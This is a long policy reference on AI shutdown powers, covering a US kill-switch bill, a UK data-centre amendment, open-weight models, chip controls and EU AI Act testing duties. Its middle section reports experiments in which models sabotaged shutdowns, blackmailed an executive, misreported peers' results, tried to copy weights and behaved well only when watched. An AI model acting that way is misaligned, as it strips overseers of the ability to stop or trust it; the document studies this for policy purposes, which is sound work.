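Users might also get no useful warning, because the company's duty to notify them begins when the order arrives. Some would not know that the notice concerned them. Nikki Bhargava told TechTarget that large companies don't always know when a supplier has switched on AI features in a product they use. A hospital, for example, might not learn that its scheduling software depends on a particular model until the software stops working.

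This objection is strong against sudden, total shutdowns but weaker against the duty to have a switch, since a company that can suspend one account or one kind of request has less need to cut off every user, as Anthropic did in June. The most useful change would be to require the graduated measures, including a tested way to move essential services to an earlier version of the model.

### Unclear triggers and political misuse

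Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for AI kill switches leave "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would stop and when their use would be justified. The House bill settles who decides but is much less clear on the other two points.

The bill defines loss of control by the model's goals, which may not cover one of Lieu's own examples. In April an AI agent deleted a software company's entire production database and, when asked, explained that it had been trying to fix a credentials mismatch. That may well have been the goal it was given, and the problem was how it pursued it. Yet one of the bill's own examples is a model that acts against instructions in a "high-stakes context", a phrase the bill also leaves undefined. The sabotage trigger doesn't specify that the model must be the saboteur, so an employee's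 interference with a shutdown might count. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would work out which incidents count. The bill gives the agency express power to redefine covered companies and covered technology, but not covered incidents.

Unclear triggers would also make political misuse possible. The Next Web reports that unnamed critics worry that an administration that has barred Anthropic from federal use and called it "radical left" could use a shutdown power as a political weapon. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that a judge found the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist the company was probably unlawful retaliation for its speech. Suspicion of the bill extends beyond the administration's opponents. On the conservative site Townhall, Charles (2026) warned in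 the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that the government could shut down AI "on a whim".

Under the Act, the Secretary would have to make a finding, consult two other officials, report to Congress and defend the order in court. Commerce followed fewer formalities when it acted in June. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint that Washington has enormous power over frontier models and no coherent framework for using it. Lieu likewise calls export control a "blunt trade instrument" and argues that an emergency is the wrong time to invent a procedure.

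But the bill would not repeal the export power. An official who wanted to punish a company could use whichever law was easier to invoke, which might be the new one if "concealment" were read loosely enough. The power to suspend individual users is open to similar misuse. After a covered incident, the Secretary could name accounts to suspend because they posed a risk of breaking a company's terms of service, which has little to do with catastrophe. A tighter definition of concealment would help, as would having orders expire automatically unless a court extended them.

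Foreign users also fear a US "kill switch" over AI models. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told American diplomats to play down those fears, a day before Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Only the company that receives an order can use the bill's appeal procedure, although a customer sued over the June order.

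## Experiments on whether AI models accept being shut down

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop their models, whereas researchers since 2025 have been testing whether a model that learns of a coming shutdown lets it happen. In some tests, models interfered most of the time. These results are worrying, but they aren't evidence that kill switches don't work, because the researchers had put the switch where the models could tamper with it.

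### Asking a model to stop, and stopping it anyway

An instruction to stop is only one of the inputs that affect what a model does, along with its task and everything else it has read. However the model responds to that instruction, the developer can stop it externally by ending the processes that run it or cutting off its passwords and network access. This works only while the model can't interfere with those controls, and Perez warns that a sufficiently capable system could find a way around an attempt to interrupt it.

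A legal shutdown duty needs an external stop, because the model that most needs stopping may be the least likely to cooperate, and retraining can change its willingness. An external stop is also easier to check, since an inspector can ask for a drill and time it. Congress made a similar choice in 1893 when, as Perez notes, it required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes, which let the engineer slow the whole train without relying on a brakeman in each car.

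A model's willingness to stop is still useful. A cooperative agent won't disable the external stop before anyone uses it, which matters when agents can gain administrator rights, as OpenAI's did in July. It can also finish or reverse a partly completed payment before it halts. And it may obey a message to stop when it is running on a machine that the developer's controls don't reach.

### Palisade Research's tests in 2025

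In May 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave models basic maths problems to solve on a computer they could operate. After the third problem, a warning appeared that asking for the next one would shut the computer down, according to Futurism. A model could allow the shutdown, or try to keep the computer running and finish the problems.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to comply. When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", it interfered in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied.

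One sentence removed most of the resistance, but a 7% interference rate is far too high for a control that has to work every time. If a developer sent a stop message to 1,200 agents that behaved like o3, about 84 would interfere.

In October 2025, Palisade published results from tests with clearer, stronger instructions that put compliance with the shutdown above everything else. Resistance fell in most models but did not disappear. xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time. *Existential Indifference* (2026) cites a peak of 97% in Palisade's work despite explicit instructions not to interfere. Models also resisted more when the researchers told them that they would never run again. In December, Palisade repeated the experiment with a robot and found some resistance, which instructions reduced but did not eliminate.

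### Unfinished tasks, unclear instructions or self-preservation

According to Chin, Palisade suggests that training may be partly responsible. Developers train models on maths and coding by rewarding correct final answers, so a model may learn to treat anything that keeps it from the answer as an obstacle. Alternatively, the models may not have known which of two conflicting instructions to follow. The most alarming possibility is that they place some value on their own survival.

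Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tried to separate these explanations by running a similar test on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers varied the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, and ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
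| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but shutdown comes only after the task | 100% |

Gemini complied immediately in 7% of runs. The team counted any other response as a failure, including first trying to save its work or hand in its answers early, so the other 93% of runs did not necessarily all involve sabotage. Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

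The last two rows are the best evidence against a strong survival drive. A model that valued its own existence should have resisted when the researchers threatened to wipe it, and just as much after finishing its work. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under the clearest instructions. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions had caused the original resistance. It called the resistance a risk of accidents and saw no strong evidence that models were pursuing their own agenda.

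That seems right about this test, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified wording in its own version of the test, the wording worked less well than DeepMind's. Both were attempts at a clear instruction, and an engineer writing a third would have to test it to know how well it worked. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, a tester can be about 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 0.3%, and a rate of 0.3% would mean about 30 failures among 10,000 agents. The team also expects that resistance could return in a modified test.

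The models' written reasoning makes all of these results harder to interpret. When Gemini had no advance warning of the shutdown, its reasoning in a third of the runs where it failed to comply included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. With the warning, there were fewer failures, but 89% of them included this reasoning. If a model suspects it is being tested, it may behave better or worse than it would in real use.

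A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the team's explanation overlooks instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it keeps running. On this view, the model did reason that a shutdown would interfere with its goal, and a clear instruction merely outweighed that reasoning. The commenter also argued that longer and harder training could strengthen the reasoning, and that nobody can write an instruction in advance for every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish a particular task is different from a general tendency to stay on, and that the experiment gave no evidence of one.

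The difference between those two matters less for a shutdown law than for a theory of model motivation. A developer in an emergency will nearly always be stopping agents in the middle of a task, and the reassuring result in the last row of the table comes from the situation least like an emergency.

Better tests of self-preservation remove the unfinished task. *Existential Indifference* describes one in which a model judges whether a company should replace its current software with a new candidate. The researchers tell the model in some runs that it is the current software and in others that it is the candidate. A model that invents switching costs when it is the current software but dismisses the same costs when it is the candidate is biased towards itself. Even this bias would not establish a motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026),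 which gives a small model a forced choice between continuing and stopping, warns that choosing to continue does not demonstrate any intention to survive.

### Training can change the answer

Developers can train a model to accept shutdown or to argue against it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes deliberately training models to argue against shutdown. In the training examples, the model explained what would be lost if it were replaced, such as unfinished work and working relationships. The researchers then tested the trained models in 36 new scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar threats, in conversations of up to eight turns. A separate model scored each conversation for self-preservation from 1 to 10. In one conversation that scored 8, the model openly argued for staying on but did not refuse or deceive.

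In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in a fictional firm. Some learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and several tried to blackmail the executive. Chin reports that training on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI later cut the blackmail rate in Anthropic's test from 65% to 19%, and that newer Claude models score at or near zero. Anthropic still found other kinds of misbehaviour in later tests, including secret tampering with code.

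A shutdown test result therefore applies to only one version of a model. A customer who licenses the weights and retrains them could unintentionally make the model less likely to shut down when instructed, and the developer's earlier results would no longer apply to that copy.

### What the 2026 studies found

In 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz studied whether a model would help shut down another model. Fortune (2026) reported in April on a working paper that covered seven models. The conference version, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, covers eight: GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and the Chinese models GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

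In some scenarios, the tested model graded another model's work, and a low grade would lead to that model's shutdown. In others, it managed files on a server that held the other model's weights. The researchers told it about its past dealings with the other model but never asked it to protect that model. All eight models tested still protected the other model at least some of the time. They misreported results, disabled the shutdown, tried to copy the weights elsewhere, or behaved properly only when they expected to be monitored.

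The highest rate across many combinations of model and scenario was 99%, for a peer with a good record of cooperation. The models also protected some peers that they recognized as uncooperative.

These results are harder to explain as an attempt to finish the task, because protecting the peer meant doing the task badly. They also don't show that AI systems are loyal to each other. When other researchers replaced the peer with a human employee who faced dismissal, the models they tested were about as protective. Misplaced leniency would explain both results. Whatever the cause, a developer can use an AI monitor to raise the alarm but should not make a shutdown depend on another model's cooperation.

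In October, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* reported on a study by the Stuttgart researcher Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues that found an average shutdown sabotage rate of 38%. This average is hard to interpret because the rate varies so much with the model and the instructions.

In October, OpenAI disclosed a case from ordinary work that may be more informative. An internal model working as a research assistant had read a Slack conversation and learned that a system update would shut it down. It considered having something outside its environment restart it, then dropped the idea. It saved handover notes, warned a researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. After receiving the key, it completed the move to a new environment by itself.

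Preparing for the shutdown was mostly what a good assistant should do, and the researcher had a chance to say no. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not consider it misaligned, but noted that a model that prepares for shutdowns could make other incidents more serious. The same preparation would be unwelcome if the developer were shutting down a model because it was dangerous. An external stop would then also have to prevent any restart the agent had already arranged.

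The leading developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, and the rates for newer ones could be higher or lower. Overall safety ratings don't show how likely an agent is to obey a stop message. For example, in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. That estimate covers far more than shutdown.

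### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a game between a robot and a human to work out when a machine would have a good reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot believes that its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. A well-informed human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the robot's choices are worth:

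Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switch off: 0

Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to the human is best because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacks. If the human presses the switch, the action must have been bad, so a robot with the same goals as the human serves them better by being stopped.

The advantage shrinks as the human makes more mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

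0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 6 − 14e

This stays above zero until the human is wrong about 43% of the time. A more confident robot is less patient:

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Act | Defer to a perfect human | Human error rate at which deferring stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | About 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | About 10% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Any error at all |

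Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a more forgiving kind of human error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, but they reach the same conclusion, that a robot sure of what the human wants has no reason to defer to a human who might be wrong. Sometimes that is desirable, as with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

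The result depends on several strong assumptions. The robot must be trying to benefit the human but be unsure whether its action will. The human must usually know better, and must get to decide before the action happens. Waiting must have no downside. The human's decision must also be the robot's only source of further information, because otherwise the robot might disable the switch, find out more for itself and then decide. Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

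Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original's mathematical assumptions typically unrealistic and extends the result to any pattern of belief and human error. *The Oversight Game* (2025) covers repeated decisions. In it, the machine learns from rewards when to ask a human, so its deference doesn't have to come from uncertainty about what the human wants.

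Today's models don't clearly meet the first assumption. Rewarding a model for correct answers gives it a fairly definite goal, and Palisade's maths test left little doubt about what counted as success. An instruction that puts shutdown first changes what counts as success, which may be why it worked so well.

Even a machine that met every assumption would be a poor basis for a shutdown order, because it would defer only as long as it considered the person at the switch a good enough judge. In June, Anthropic thought the government was wrong about Fable 5 and kept the model running until it received a letter backed by criminal penalties. A model that was equally sure of itself would have the same reason to keep going, and the threat of prison would not deter it.

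## Published model weights, and shutdown through data centres and chips

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot shut down the copies that other people run. Governments can therefore intervene only in the decision to publish, before outside copies exist, or afterwards through the computers that run those copies.

### What an order to Moonshot AI would stop

On July 27, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3, along with a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (闫, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

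If the Chinese government decided that K3 was dangerous and ordered Moonshot to shut it down, Moonshot could close its own chatbot and its paid service for programmers, and stop using the model internally. It could also ask Hugging Face and similar sites to delete the model's weights. That would slow new downloads, but anyone who already had a copy could pass it on.

The order would not stop other companies from running K3 for their own customers, and such hosts can be very large. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American host Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day across all the models it runs, about twice what OpenAI's service for programmers handled at the end of March. A Chinese order wouldn't bind an American host, and Moonshot cannot switch off another company's servers. An American order could bind such a host, and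 the AI Kill Switch Act would cover the largest ones, but the government would have to find each one and order it separately.

Private copies are harder to find. If each weight takes up 4 bits, or half a byte, which is a common form of compression, the whole model needs

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes

or 1.4 terabytes of memory. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips have about 2.3 terabytes between them, so a single server could run K3. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which rules out most hobbyists but not a university, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group. People can also rent one by the hour.

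Nobody knows how many copies of K3 exist. As a rough guide to the scale, *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, cites a Hugging Face report in which Chinese open models made up about 41% of downloads worldwide over a year, though many people who download a model never run it.

The lawyer Andrellos Mitchell told TechRound that a kill switch assumes a central point of control that AI does not have, which is true of K3 but not of closed models. Under the June order, Fable 5 went offline worldwide in one evening. Because a developer cannot shut down copies it does not control, SB 1047 had covered only those "controlled by a developer".

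### How long control of an ability lasts

This would matter less if open-weight models were many years behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured the gap in days. For each open model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights came out to the release of the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high on a general index of AI ability.

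| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The gap then grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. On December 3 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

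The June order kept Claude Fable 5 under export controls for 18 days. K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 148 days after Fable 5's launch, and the model scored higher than Fable 5 ever had. So if Commerce had kept Fable 5 offline permanently, it would have withheld that general level of ability from the public for about five months at most. Ergo, the American model that now scores at a level no public model had reached before Fable 5, comes from Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass that led to the order.

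A particular dangerous ability may spread faster or slower than the average measured by a general index. In June Huxiu judged that Chinese models were close to American ones on short tasks but lost track of information on long tasks involving many files and tools. It expected them to need another one to two years to catch up on complex coding agents. By August, Cloutier and colleagues considered K3 and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had built Anthropic's business. The later judgment deserves more weight because it concerns newer models. A Mozilla report in September put the gap at about four months, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

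Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the time between a developer first having an ability and anyone being able to download a model with it is longer than the table suggests. This is one reason for testing duties to begin before release.

The value of a few months' delay depends on the danger. Software makers can use the time to find and fix weaknesses, as Anthropic's selected partners were doing with Mythos. A delay of three to six months helps much less against biological weapons, because nobody can immunize people against a new pathogen that quickly.

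### Stolen weights and developers abroad

A developer has no more control over a stolen copy of the weights than over a published one. The stolen copy will probably spread less, since the thief has reasons to keep it secret and no reputable company would host it. But the developer may not know it exists.

The size of the file gives some protection. At one byte per weight, a model as large as K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, copying it out would take

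(2.8 × 10¹² × 8) / 10⁹ = 22,400 seconds

which is a little over six hours, hardly longer than OpenAI took in July to begin stopping its agents after an alert. If the developer limits traffic out of the secure environment to ten million bits a second, the same copy takes 26 days, and somebody has time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. They do nothing against an employee who walks out with a disk, and a shutdown duty does nothing once the copy has left. Only a duty to secure the weights beforehand, like the one SB 1047 put ahead of training, bears on theft at all.

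Developers abroad may ignore a shutdown order. Moonshot could stop K3 on its own servers, but the US and British governments can't force it to. They can threaten its business in their own countries, which works on a company with a lot of business there. In October the British government proposed to extend its reach abroad anyway. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A foreign company with no British customers could refuse and lose little, and even one that cooperated fully could not recall weights it had already published.

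### Testing a model that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do what Anthropic did with Fable 5 and withdraw the model or add a filter later, so it needs to judge correctly whether the model is safe before publishing it.

A model with published weights also faces a harder safety test. The developer of a closed model can argue that strong safeguards make a dangerous ability acceptable. That argument mostly fails for published weights, because other people can cheaply remove the safeguards. The test has to consider what the most dangerous version somebody could make from the file would be able to do, including after retraining or with tools that don't exist yet.

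Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous the model could become if others retrained it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. These versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger threshold. This is the right kind of test, but its result depends on how good OpenAI's researchers were at making the model more dangerous, and anyone who has downloaded the weights since then could do better.

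The most promising published result on safeguards that survive retraining comes from leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts on dangerous biology out of the data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of retraining on such texts, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. Filtering did not harm their other abilities.

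That sounds like a great deal of retraining, but the formula from the start of this reference gives

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

At the chip speed and price assumed for the AI Kill Switch Act, this would take less than nine hours on one chip and cost about $22. A casual user might give up before then, but a criminal group with any budget would not. Finding 300 million tokens of suitable text may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so giving them document search restores some of the ability.

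Developers have to filter data before training, so filtering can't repair a finished model. It also works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses without making the model bad at most other things, but finding a flaw in a program draws on the same knowledge as writing the program.

An easier precaution is to delay publishing the weights. A developer can first offer the model through its own servers for a few months, while it can still switch the model off, and publish the weights only if it finds nothing alarming. The developer would lose some of the attention that comes with an early release and learn little about what people could do with the model by retraining it, but it would see how the public tries to misuse the model.

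### The case for publishing anyway

Users like open weights in large part because nobody can take them back. A British company that had downloaded a model would have kept it through the June order. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, cited that order in Parliament four days later as a reason to worry about dependence on foreign suppliers, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

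Open weights also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July break-in. Outside researchers can examine a published model without asking its developer for access. 闫 argues on grounds of fairness that open models give poorer countries and small innovators advanced tools they could not otherwise afford. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a commercial case, seeing open models, which companies can adapt into agents for their own work, as a complement to strong closed ones (Lambert, 2026, *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*).

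For most models these benefits easily outweigh the risk. The case for publishing is much weaker for a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, because one malicious user could do more harm than all the good users could offset. Developers sometimes answer that withholding such a model achieves little, because a competitor will publish a similar one within months. The gap figures partly support this. But every developer can make the same excuse, and if one holds back, the delay may still be useful.

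### The British data-centre amendment

If a government can't reach a model's weights, it can try to shut down the computers that run the model. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment giving British ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or an AI system inside one. The campaign group ControlAI worked on the text with Sobel, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs signed the amendment, including two Conservatives.

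The proposal was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates British rules on protecting essential computer systems. Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a breach of important computer systems, and that the breach posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life.

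The amendment is better drafted than the AI Kill Switch Act in several ways. It would require data centres to hold regular emergency exercises and to have secure channels for receiving orders, which would make it harder to send a forged order. An operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before restarting. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. The amendment does not explicitly require confirmation that a particular model has stopped, but an inspector could verify from a site's electricity meter that the whole site had shut down.

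The weakness is in the definition of an emergency, which requires that a data centre has "used or deployed" the AI system at fault. The amendment defines this as making the system available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A criminal who rents one server to run a private copy of K3 has not made it available to anyone else, and OpenAI's agents in July ran inside the company's own test. Read literally, the power would cover neither case, even if the machines were in London.

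The amendment may also miss smaller sites. The bill generally regulates only data centres with at least one megawatt of computing equipment, or ten megawatts if a company runs the centre for itself. An eight-chip server draws around 14 kilowatts, so about 70 would fit below the lower threshold. The amendment borrows the bill's definition of a data centre, but it isn't clear whether the threshold comes with it. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron proposed letting the regulator bring in a smaller site if its failure would seriously affect the country, but this would still exclude a room with one dangerous server (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

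Shutting down a whole data centre would also stop everything else in it. Sobel quoted the government's view that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity", including public services. Stopping only the model requires knowing which machines run it, and an operator that only rents out space and power usually doesn't know what its tenants are running. Large cloud services also move work automatically to another site when one fails, so cutting the power in London might restart the model in Dublin. Operators can already switch off a building, but methods for switching off one customer's model across several buildings without the customer's help are much less developed.

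The Commons debated the amendment on June 16 but never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments that went to a vote, all of which lost. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea in the House of Lords as a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

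The UK government rejected the proposed kill switch on September 11. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*, 2026). It argued that blocking a model inside Britain would do little if the same model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that one country's switch would be largely ineffective without AI providers' cooperation, according to a Slovenian report (Monitor, *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*, 2026).

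The objection holds for an attack from abroad, which is probably the more likely kind. It is weaker for a model running on British machines, where a local order might be the only one that could stop an open-weight copy. This is a narrow use, which is appropriate for a last-resort power.

On October 19 the government tabled its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. The bill was still passing between the two Houses at the start of December, and the Lords were due to consider it again on December 7. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) mentions no shutdown power in its summary, but describes a requirement that regulated companies give initial notice of a serious incident within 24 hours, compared with 15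 days in the AI Kill Switch Act.

Another set of government amendments may matter more. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a power to order providers of essential services to stop using or disable a supplier's goods or services if those goods or services create a risk to national security, wherever the supplier is based. A minister could therefore order a power company to switch off a Chinese model running on the company's own servers, which no order to the model's developer could achieve. It is uncertain whether a free download counts as goods that somebody "provided", and the power would not cover an attacker's copy. But it would cut off far less than closing a data centre would, and the order would go to the user, the one party certain to know where its copy is.

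### Chips that report their location or stop working

Running K3 at a useful speed requires specialised chips, which few companies make, so some proposals would build controls into the chips themselves. The most modest is a location check to detect chips smuggled into countries under export controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require this check on advanced chips sold abroad.

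The check works by timing a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most

300,000 km/s × 0.005 s = 1,500 km

away, and signals in optical fibre are slower, which brings this down to about 1,000 km. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was in Malaysia and had not gone to mainland China. A cheat can add delay and make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer without extracting the key or getting it to sign elsewhere. A smuggled chip may just not answer, in which case the government learns that something is wrong but not where the chip is.

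This technology is fairly close to ready. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. A voluntary check will mostly confirm the location of honest customers' chips. It also stops nothing by itself, because the seller or the government still has to act on the results.

Remote disabling would go further. In the best-known design, a chip works only while it holds a valid digital licence, which the issuer can refuse to renew. This could in principle stop any model on the chip, no matter who trained it or how its user had modified it.

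If licences last 30 days, a chip keeps running for an average of 15 days, and for up to 30, after the government decides to stop it. That is far too slow for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. One-day licences would be more useful in an emergency, but any licensing outage longer than a day would then stop every chip that depended on the service, including those in hospitals. The chip also cannot reliably identify which model it is running, so the switch would stop all of its work.

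An inspector could check that the mechanism works by letting a licence expire on a sample of chips. Making sure that owners can't bypass it is much harder, because they physically possess the chips and have as much time as they like. Remote licensing for AI chips still exists only as proposals and prototypes.

Nvidia opposes built-in kill switches in chips, arguing in an August 2025 post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that they would be a permanent weakness for hackers to exploit. It also had sales to protect, since Chinese regulators had summoned it a few days earlier over suspicions that its chips contained tracking and shutdown functions. Buyers elsewhere have similar concerns about Chinese equipment. In the June debate transcribed by Westminster Brief, one MP said Norway and Denmark had discovered that hundreds of buses imported from China could be disabled remotely.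 A country that requires a switch in the chips it exports should expect customers to look for another supplier, and China is developing its own chips.

Chips already in use would be the last to come under control. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had a working switch from now on, chips without one would still provide an eighth of the total after three years. That share might be small enough to limit who could train the largest models, but a single server of old chips could still run K3.

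## The EU AI Act's testing duties and recall powers

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission make developers of general-purpose models restrict, withdraw or recall them. Almost six weeks later, in September, the UK government rejected a similar power to shut down dangerous AI. The Act has also required developers of the most capable models to test them since August 2025. Unlike SB 1047, it lets an official demand a stop, but its testing duties don't require developers to build a kill switch.

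### Which models the duties cover

The testing duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, which could cause large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model gets this status if it matches the capabilities of the most advanced models or if the Commission designates it. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP meets the first condition. The Commission can designate a model below that threshold, such as a small model that has learned from a larger one.

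Under the *EU AI Act* (2024), a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can then contest the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives these developers four duties. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model or try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale and use. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

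The Act excuses free open-source models from some paperwork, but a table in Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024) lists no such exception for these four duties. A developer that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk must therefore test it just as OpenAI must test a closed one. The European Commission says models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### From four duties to a procedure

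Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or how good a result must be. In July 2025, independent experts supplied much of this detail in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a procedure that companies can choose to follow.

A company that signs the Code must first write a safety framework, then approve it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release. During development, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training compute. Before release, it fully assesses at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

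The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A signatory must therefore consider whether its model might resist a shutdown, which makes experiments like Palisade's relevant evidence. But the Code doesn't set a time limit for a shutdown or require a drill.

For each of the four risks, the company defines measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It also decides which levels are acceptable, with a safety margin. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if the risk is acceptable by these criteria. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is stricter than SB 1047 in that it covers continued development. But the company still sets the criteria itself, and the Commission's AI Office, which enforces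 these rules, doesn't approve them before release.

The company must also send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the decision to proceed. The report must describe the tests and results, compare the model's risks with and without safeguards, and name the conditions under which the justification would fail. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report at least every six months.

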